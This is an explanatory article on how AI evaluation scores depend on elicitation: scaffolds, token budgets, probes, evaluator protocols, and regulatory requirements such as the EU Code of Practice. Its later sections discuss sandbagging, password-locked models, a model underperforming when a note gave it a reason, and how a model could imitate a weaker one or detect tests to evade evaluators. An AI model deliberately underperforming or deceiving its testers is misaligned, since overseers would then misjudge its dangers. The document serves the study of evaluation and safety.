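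A more serious objection is that the probe may have learned the task itself. A classifier trained on labelled answers might pick up facts from its training questions, or learn which kinds of answer tend to be right, and so display knowledge that the model does not use. Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions:

- The probe is linear, so it can only add up activations with fixed weights and has little room to compute anything new.
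- They removed test questions from the training set, and for spouses they also removed people who would have appeared on both sides.
- They chose kinds of question whose answers are hard to guess. A probe could do well on capital cities by favouring famous ones, but this would hardly help it to identify someone's husband.
- They trained it mostly on questions that the model answers correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. Otherwise it might have learned to detect whether the model knows the subject, which does not help to choose between two answers to the same question.

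They explain the reasons for the last choice but did not test whether other ways of training the probe would have gone wrong.

The training examples also make it less likely that the probe picked out correct answers because they were unfamiliar to the model. This was a concern because, in the most striking cases, the correct answer was the only candidate that the model had not generated itself. In the probe's training set, however, the correct answers were the model's top choices and the wrong ones came from more random sampling. A probe that had learned to rely on familiarity would therefore have ranked an answer that the model never generates near the bottom.

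The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. A classifier trained on the external scores might have narrowed the gap, so the 40% figure could overstate how much knowledge can be detected only from inside the model.

This knowledge is also hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe pick the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The probe can only choose among answers it is given, so someone still has to supply the name that the model leaves out.

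By the prompt-based definition, neither the probe nor the 1,000 failed samples show whether a model can answer these questions. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, and they note that a carefully designed instruction might have done significantly better.

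## How far evaluation scores move with the test procedure

Developers and government institutes usually test a released model inside a *scaffold* (also called a harness), software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act many times before it finishes. The score then depends on both the model and how the testers set up the scaffold. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score under a given procedure and the best score that elicitation can reach. Nobody knows the best score, so testers cannot measure the gap exactly, but they can change one part of a procedure and see how far the score moves. Some of the movement may come from skill the model already had, and some from what the new procedure supplies, such as a search engine.

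### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may not represent the same improvement as ten extra points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit. They take a model trained with an amount of computation $C$, add an enhancement such as a new prompt or tool, and look up the new score. They then estimate $C'$, the computation it would take to train a model of the same family to that score without the enhancement. The *compute-equivalent gain* is the ratio of the two:

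$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much computation to train. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, giving the smaller model a chain-of-thought prompt raised the score by more than switching to the larger model did, so the prompt was worth at least a ninefold increase in training computation. The prompt added no tools, so the gain came almost entirely from skill the model already had.

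Toolformer is a model with fewer than seven billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The compute-equivalent gain is above 20, but this figure is for the model and its tools together, since the calculator did the arithmetic and the search engine supplied facts.

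Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised scores on some benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some enhancements made each answer more expensive to produce, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more.

Expressing gains as equivalent training compute can exaggerate them. If larger models do hardly any better on a test, even a modest gain is equivalent to a very large increase in compute. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, using a web browser and choosing the best of several answers improved a small version of GPT-3 more than a 220-fold increase in training compute did. This may be as much because size helps so little on this test as because browsers are useful. A gain on one test also may not carry over to another. Toolformer got no better at translation,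 although one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. When they repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with newer models, the gains were smaller.

### Post-training against scaffolding

METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measured such gains directly. It ran versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as *agents*, meaning that a scaffold let the model choose an action, see the result and choose again. The 195 tasks included building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering hard science questions. None of the tasks had been used to develop the agents.

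METR tested the GPT-4 base model in a simple scaffold with two tools, a command line and Python, and it succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. The fine-tuned version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30% in the same scaffold. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Only the model changed, so the gain came from the fine-tuning. It is unclear how much of it reflects skills the base model already had, because the fine-tuning may also have taught the model new things about acting as an agent.

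METR then tried to improve the agent itself by changing the prompt format and adding tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best. With these changes, the success rate rose another 8 points, to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Even if the gain is real, some of it comes from the new tools and the human ratings.

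METR tentatively concludes that it is hard to greatly improve a model that its developer has already fine-tuned well for this kind of work. The comparison may overstate some gains. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% is probably too low a starting point. It also kept some groups of tasks only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one task in the group, which may have magnified the differences between agents. The comparison may also understate the possible gains, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service and left many known techniques untried. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

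### One model, two harnesses

A much larger gap appeared in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trying things. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

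The harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grows too long, it replaces the record with a shorter version (*compaction*).

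OpenAI had described the effect of these features two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then in use discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize's later result is stronger evidence because the foundation ran both harnesses itself, on games it does not publish. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own model, and anyone can practise on the public games.

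ARC Prize also varied the *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model thinks. The table gives the scores, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
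| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Small differences within a column mean little because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run. But the effort setting clearly mattered in the Standard harness and hardly mattered in the other. A tester who used only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much extra thinking helps Astra in general.

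The Provider Adapter gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, which human players remember anyway. It supplies no rules, hints or program for solving the games. Most of the gap is therefore skill that Astra had but the Standard harness did not bring out. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code and built maze solvers and search programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

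The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other developers' models under the same minimal conditions. The 99.9% score better indicates what Astra can do when someone uses it as OpenAI intended, but ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the harness carries forward, so outsiders can check less of how the model reached its result.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the reported jump came from the change of harness.

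### Bigger token budgets

Testers also usually limit how many tokens an agent can use before a test ends. In 2024, METR allowed 500,000 per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution would need, and its agents had stopped improving by that limit. METR counted the whole prompt again at every step, so an agent that rereads a 10,000-token history 50 times reaches the limit even if it writes very little.

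Newer models can make use of far larger token budgets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a set of narrow computer security tasks and found that they solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, with some taking up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

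In these tests the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that solved 40% of the tasks with 10 million tokens and gained 5 points per doubling would need four doublings, or 160 million tokens, to reach 60%, and four more, or 2.56 billion tokens, to reach 80%. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, so the curves could shift.

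AISI also built two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for a model to attack in a long series of steps, and tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special knowledge from the operator. But changing the model made more difference than changing the budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8.

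A larger budget adds no tools or facts, although a longer run does let the agent learn more from its failed commands. Of all the changes to a test, it comes closest to just letting the model finish. Other ways of using more computation change the test more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger budgets, compaction and repeated submissions. In some of the runs with repeated submissions, the model learned whether its last answer was correct, which is outside information that it would have in real use only if something could check its answers. In the study, newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed limit can increasingly understate what models can do as they improve. According to The Decoder, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs also grows with the time a human expert would take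 over the task. A limit set for short tasks would therefore stop models before they finish longer ones.

Using more tokens does not always produce a better result. *Beyond Success Rate*, a 2026 study of security agents, found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the token budget. But on BOTS v1, where agents investigate an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models used. This compares different models, so it doesn't show whether Opus would have scored higher with more tokens. The study recommends a fairer comparison, which is to take one completed run and work out what the same model would have scored if the tester had stopped it earlier, as METR did in 2024. This method also has a flaw, since a model that knew it had little time might have worked differently.

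Testers sometimes set a low token limit on purpose. For one set of tasks, AISI capped runs at 2.5 million tokens to estimate each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Without the cap, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI says that the cap and its simple scaffold lower the scores, and that it accepts this so that it can compare models.

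### How evaluators look for the higher score

If scores depend so much on the procedure, evaluators need rules for deciding when they have tried hard enough. In guidelines from the same month as its agent study, METR (2024) proposes dividing the tasks into a development set, which evaluators may use to improve the agent, and a test set, which they hold back for the final score. The work then goes as follows:

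1. Fine-tune the model at least for following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best scaffold available.
2. Run it on the development set, read the failures and sort them by how easily they could be fixed.
3. Improve the prompts, scaffold or training, and run the development set again.
4. Stop when all the easily fixed failures are gone and every other major type has been dealt with. Evaluators may also stop after tackling the five most important causes if new kinds of failure keep appearing.
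5. Run the test set, correct only the failures that the rules allow, and leave the rest.

The sorting in step 2 determines which failures count against the model. METR calls a failure *spurious* if it has little to do with the model's ability and has a simple fix that would work on almost any task, such as a refusal on ethical grounds or a bug that cuts off the instructions. A *real* failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. *Tradeoffs* are failures with an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on others. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could be told to hurry, but it would then make more mistakes on other tasks.

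Evaluators must correct for spurious failures even on the test set, either by repairing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. These choices can give different scores. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and succeeds on half of the 80 it attempts. Counting the refusals as successes gives 60%. If the model would also succeed on half of the refused tasks, rerunning them gives about 50%, the same as Harding and Sharadin's method of scoring only real attempts. The 60% figure is more cautious for an evaluator worried about missing a danger, but it overstates what the model showed.

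METR's rules deliberately favour high scores. Evaluators may choose which runs to exclude or repeat, but not in a way that lowers the total score. They also look for signs that a score is too high, such as a much better result on the development set than on the test set, which suggests they tuned the agent to particular tasks. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests having another team try to improve it, and checking the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

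METR's guidelines are meant to estimate what someone could achieve with a model after a moderate amount of further work, including better tools, so a high score does not show that the model had all the skill from the start. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation with them or tested whether failures fall into these three groups.

The UK institute AISI standardised its own practice in 2025. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes its checklist for researchers. They first choose a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot study. They must also keep test material out of anything used to improve the agent. They then fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones,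 so that colleagues do not repeat the failures.

AISI also considers who might misuse the model, which METR's procedure treats more briefly. Attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A score achieved with several cooperating copies of a model and a large budget describes what a well-funded group could do, and may be a poor guide to what an amateur could do. The post announcing the protocol sets no token budget or stopping rule. METR's stopping rule is based on types of failure and also gives no number for how long a run should last. Scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, so the choice of when to stop can affect them as much as the prompt does.

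### What published results leave out

Readers can allow for these effects only if a report describes the procedure. AISI is fairly open about the limits of its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model did not complete a cyber range built around industrial control systems, but AISI explains that it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range. The failure is therefore little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI also reports that the budget was 100 million tokens and that it expects higher scores with a larger budget.

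Developers' launch figures can be harder to interpret. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, lists three of OpenAI's security results for GPT-6 Astra: 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym and 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of taking compiled programs apart. The last figure is a pass@4 score, and a model that solved each task only 70% of the time would reach 99.2% with four independent attempts. Willison's list doesn't give the number of attempts for the other two scores.

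Academic papers disclose much less. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. They used a language model to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of about a quarter of the papers. The figures here are from the September 2026 revision of the paper, which first appeared in May.

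| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy, in the full text | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was switched on, in the full text | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation, in the full text | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, in the full text | 5.6% |
| Whether reasoning was switched on, in the abstract | 2.2% |
| Every setting that applied, in the full text | 1.2% |

The figures on reasoning and tools cover only papers whose main model had those features. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about AI or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. A reader of such an abstract may conclude that AI fails at diagnosis when the paper tested only one older model, without tools, on a single plain prompt.

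The models were often old as well. On an index of general capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The 10.45-point gap is uncertain because most papers give no test date, and for those the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The researchers found a gap under every assumption they tried, but its size varied.

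Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how omissions could add up. They start with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, and reduce it to 9.9% in nine successive steps, which include removing tools, reasoning and a good scaffold. Only three of the steps rest on direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also changes the model, so the example cannot show how much of the fall is due to elicitation. They also say METR showed that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the model version, but in METR's 2024 agent study the two effects were about equal.

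The audit did not repeat any of the experiments, so it cannot show how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better procedure. Some papers may also have used tools without mentioning them. Gringras and Salahshoor had expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions, but found no clear difference.

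## When a low score shows that a capability is absent

A low test score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that the model has it. This matters because developers and regulators usually want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power station, and they would like to conclude from a low score that it could not.

A model that does well on a representative set of problems can do the task, provided that the scoring is right and the success is due to the model itself. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) shows how both conditions can fail. The researchers ran 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 to elicit harmful instructions, and another language model judged 40% of them successful. One of the researchers read those 90 responses and found no usable harmful content. The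 judge had often counted neatly laid-out refusals as successes. In another experiment, the researchers built a software pipeline around a very small model, with 1.2 billion weights, and it found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts of the pipeline, the model identified two of the faulty lines and could not trigger any of the flaws.

A failure establishes less, even when the scoring is perfect. Suppose a model fails a task 300 times in a row. If its success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. But this holds only for the prompt, scaffold and token budget that the testers used. Let $s(e)$ be the model's score under conditions $e$, $T$ the conditions that the testers tried, and $U$ the conditions that the model will meet later. The best test score is always a lower bound on what the model can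 do:

$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \;\leq\; \max_{e \in T \cup U} s(e)$$

To rule out a danger, a developer needs an upper bound on the later scores:

$$\max_{e \in U} s(e) \;\leq\; \max_{e \in T} s(e) + m$$

Here $m$ is a safety margin. To establish this inequality, the developer has to show not only the test results but also that the testers elicited the model's skills about as well as anyone will later, and that the model did not deliberately underperform. Even then, the bound is useful only if the test tasks represent the danger.

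According to Clymer (2025), in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, evaluators first choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a substitute task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and estimate the risk from the result. The substitute often contains only the easier parts of the dangerous work. Failing an easier part is good evidence that the model cannot do the whole if every way of causing the harm requires that part and nobody can do it for the model. Claude Mythos Preview's failure on the industrial cyber range does not meet this condition, because a human attacker might have got it past the office network.

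### Whose elicitation the test has to match

Clymer suggests using a stand-in for each person or model that the developer does not trust. The stand-in must be at least as dangerous as the original, so if it cannot cause the harm, the original probably can't either.

*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates how much a person could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. The developer hires a red team to attack its system as a stand-in for real attackers. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill, so their failure is evidence that the terrorists would fail too. Their failure is much weaker evidence about an intelligence service. The evidence also goes out of date as new methods are published that lone attackers can use, unless the developer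 asks the red team to try again with those methods.

*Generalisation-bounding elicitation* concerns the model's own behaviour. Ordinary use might bring out a dangerous skill that the model did not show in the test, even if no user is looking for it. A password-locked model is a simple example. Greenblatt and colleagues' password was an ordinary sentence that a user could type without knowing its effect, and a red team that never tried it would have underestimated the model. The stand-in is a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could. To estimate the risk of backdoors, for example, a red team prompts the model to insert as many as it can while the developer uses monitoring to try to catch them.

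### Two methods and their assumptions

Developers often prompt a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. They can use the same model for many tests. According to Clymer, a developer who wants an upper bound from this method must list the reasons the model might underperform, show that the helpful-only training removes most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely.

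He lists three such reasons. The model might be sandbagging, or it might have an aversion to harmful tasks that survived the training. It might also imitate people when it could do better by other means. For instance, if it were asked to fool a detector that reads its activations, it might write what a person would say in reply instead of working out how to fool the detector.

Training can remove a habit only if the habit appears during training. An aversion to harm probably does appear, so including a few dangerous tasks in the training examples should remove it. Sandbagging may not appear if the model does it only on the few tasks that matter most.

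Taylor and colleagues tried to unlock their models by training away refusals, which partly tests Clymer's argument. The training failed on Oak, whose lock covered a single kind of task, as the argument would predict. But it also failed on Cedar, whose lock was broad. A model can comply with every request and still do the work badly, so training against refusals may never penalise poor work.

The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model is not sandbagging. Clymer suggests checking whether the model can come up with sandbagging as a strategy, whether its score fits the trend from earlier models, and whether it fails mainly on harder problems. A model that sandbags on a few tasks leaves suspicious gaps in its results, and training is more likely to remove the habit if the model sandbags on many. This evidence helps less when nobody knows what score to expect, as when the task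 is to fool a detector.

In 2025, Clymer thought that models could not yet sandbag selectively. That assumption was already doubtful, because Mistral Large had underperformed when a developer's note gave it a reason to. It becomes harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

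The other method, *capability-specific fine-tuning*, trains the model on the dangerous task and tests it on examples it has not seen. It depends on three assumptions:

- If the model underperforms in the test, it also does so during training.
- The training penalises underperformance.
- Underperformance that the training penalises goes away.

Clymer gives an example of how the first assumption can fail. A developer has ten dangerous tasks, one of which is colluding with other AI systems, and randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. If the model sandbags only on collusion, there is an even chance that collusion is in the test and the model has not been trained on it. Oak is a real case of this, since demonstrations of other tasks hardly unlocked it.

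The developer could train on collusion itself, but might then teach the model to collude. Clymer thinks that even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Training tasks that are closer to the test are more likely to remove a lock, but they reveal less about what the model could do before. This is often acceptable when the goal is an upper bound, since teaching the model something raises its score, and overestimating a capability is the safer error.

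The second assumption fails when people cannot demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants. Training such an agent to work as people do might lower its score. A model might also recognise its own writing, imitating good demonstrations during training but doing badly when it writes the whole answer. Clymer mentions a possible remedy, inserting human-written passages into the model's answers at irregular points so that it cannot predict who will write the next word.

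The two locked Mistral models did better with a few worked examples than after full fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning penalised wrong answers. This is a counterexample to the third assumption. A developer who wants an upper bound should therefore try several methods and use the highest score.

Clymer also recommends stress tests like those Greenblatt and colleagues ran on locked models. If the method succeeded with several kinds of lock, it would be more likely to work on a model that nobody locked. Such tests can't rule out a skill beyond anything researchers have seen the model do, because researchers would have no known score to compare with.

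### What behaviour alone can establish

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a limit on any test that uses only a model's answers. It represents a model by which inputs the model can distinguish. If a model cannot distinguish two inputs, it must give both the same answer. When the inputs need different answers, at least one of the model's answers is wrong, and a test that includes both inputs will reveal the error.

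The position is different for a model that can tell more inputs apart than a weaker one can. Let $P_B(s)$ be what the stronger model perceives in input $s$, and $P_C(s)$ what the weaker one perceives. Since the stronger model loses no distinction that the weaker one makes, some function $h$ turns the first perception into the second by throwing detail away. If $E_C$ is the weaker model's rule for turning perceptions into answers, the stronger model can answer with

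$$E_C(h(P_B(s))) = E_C(P_C(s))$$

which is exactly the weaker model's answer, mistakes included. No set of questions can then distinguish the two, however hard the questions are.

Mahran illustrates this with twenty worked solutions, two for each final digit from 0 to 9. One of each pair has valid reasoning and the other has flawed reasoning. The grader reads only the final digit, so a model that mistakes an 8 for a 3 will fail on one of those digits. But a model that can spot flawed reasoning and ignores it gets the same score as a model that cannot spot it. If a second grader checks the reasoning, a willing model can show that it notices the flaws, but an unwilling model still gets the same score as an incapable one.

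Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperates. The proof shows that a perfect imitation of a weaker model exists, but not that any real model could or would produce it. An imperfect imitation may leave signs, though testers would need to know how a model that really lacks the ability behaves to recognise them. The proof also concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input distinguishes all inputs but may have no other ability.

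The result applies only to a model whose weights stay the same. Fine-tuning and random noise change the weights, so they can reveal a skill that no question would. Mahran also sees value in records that the model cannot influence, such as system logs kept by other software. A model's written explanation of its reasoning is less useful because the model controls what it writes.

### How far elicitation should go

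If a capability counted as present whenever some amount of elicitation could produce it, every model would count as dangerous. Random typing will produce a working computer virus after enough attempts, and a harmless model can learn almost anything with enough training data. A definition this broad would not help anyone decide which models to release.

A claim that a model lacks a capability is best made relative to a stated budget for eliciting it. "This model cannot design a toxin" is almost impossible to establish, but a developer can gather evidence that a team of five, with a year and a million dollars, could not get a working design from it. The budget must also include the software around the model, called the harness. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model passed between about 20% and 80% of a set of tasks, depending on its harness.

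Overstating a risk can also do harm. Riegler and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched them off for all its customers. Anthropic understood that the government was responding to a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same simple flaws without any jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if public tools can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time. This comparison shows how much a model adds to what people can already do, so that not every successful elicitation is treated as a cause for alarm.

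Heavy fine-tuning raises a similar objection, since it may teach the skill it is supposed to uncover. If customers can only send prompts, a score reached by training on thousands of expert demonstrations overstates what they could do. The objection is much weaker when the weights are public, because anyone with the data can run the same training.

A skill that nobody can elicit at a realistic cost often doesn't matter for misuse, at least on the day of release. But elicitation becomes cheaper as researchers publish better methods. If it costs a million dollars to elicit a skill today and the cost halves every six months, it will cost about $16,000 in three years. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. This isn't possible once the weights are public, because the developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with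 them. Clymer doubts that any developer could build a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community, which an upper bound on an open model's capabilities would require.

The argument based on the resources needed for elicitation also assumes that a person does the eliciting. A model that is deliberately withholding a skill can use it without extra resources once it judges that the test is over. Sandbagging therefore remains a risk even when outsiders would need a lot of resources to elicit the skill.

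Riegler and colleagues consider another version of the argument, that most attackers could not build a good scaffold because it takes rare expertise. They accept this for the typical attacker but not for states and organised criminals, and they point out that a scaffold becomes widely available once somebody publishes it. They also concede that the elicitation gap is the best argument for restricting access to a model. If a developer cannot work out what others will get from a model, limiting who can use it is a sensible precaution.

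### What the rules require in 2026

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed of these requirements. Its rules on dangerous capabilities are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to developers of the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act, including the power to demand access to a model, took effect on 2 August 2026.

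Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Developers must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers. The appendix gives fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools, scaffolding and extra computation as examples of methods. Developers must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and must test it with tools and scaffolds like those it will be used with. These duties correspond closely to what is needed to establish an upper bound on capability, but they set no token budget or number of demonstrations, so their strictness depends on what counts as the state of the art. That standard will rise as research advances, but a developer and a regulator could disagree about where it stands at a given time.

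Developers must also tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, how they elicited the model's capabilities. Their report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with the practices of eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. It records measures such as flexible token limits in computer security tests and pass@5 scores in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

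Developers also write their own safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic says it cannot specify in detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

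Some of the thresholds specify whose elicitation the testers have to match. The one for new chemical and biological weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which could use the model in place of one of a few hundred top specialists. A test run by two generalists over a weekend would not be a good measure of what that team could elicit. Arguments are more flexible than a fixed list of tests and can account for sandbagging, but they are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may differ widely over what makes a good one.

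In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it wrote in the same announcement that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so that its safety case would not depend on the low capability estimate alone.

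### Margins, retests and outside access

The Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties that the margin should cover. It does not specify the margin's size. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% on some test dangerous, and its model scores 30%. A margin of 10 points would cover a gain like the 8 points that METR got from improving its GPT-4 agent, but not one like the 36 points that separated GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses, which would take the model to 66%. Past gaps on similar tests are the obvious guide, and the Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, but a new kind of model or harness may behave differently.

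Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in scale. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but testers should not rely on a margin meant for unknown future methods to make up for known methods they forgot to use.

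Retesting keeps a bound from going out of date. The Code requires developers to update their report when new training, tools or extra computation materially change what a model can do. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. But testing too often can lead to rushed work. Anthropic missed its original three-month interval by three days because its teams were still refining their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months for this reason. Once a model's weights are public, a retest can warn people about a danger but the developer can no longer remove it, so the most thorough elicitation has to come before release.

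The Code generally requires outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, "as appropriate", to its activations and gradients. The Code lists fine-tuning as an example of an elicitation method but not among the things evaluators should have access to, so developers may differ over how much fine-tuning to allow. If Mahran is right, this access matters a great deal, because an outsider who can only ask questions cannot rule out that the model is imitating a weaker one.

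Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish each capability result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. A developer would replace "The model cannot write working exploits" with something like "The model solved 2 of 50 problems with 10 million tokens per problem, after fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations". A company that plans to give the model ten times as many tokens can then see that the test did not cover its case.
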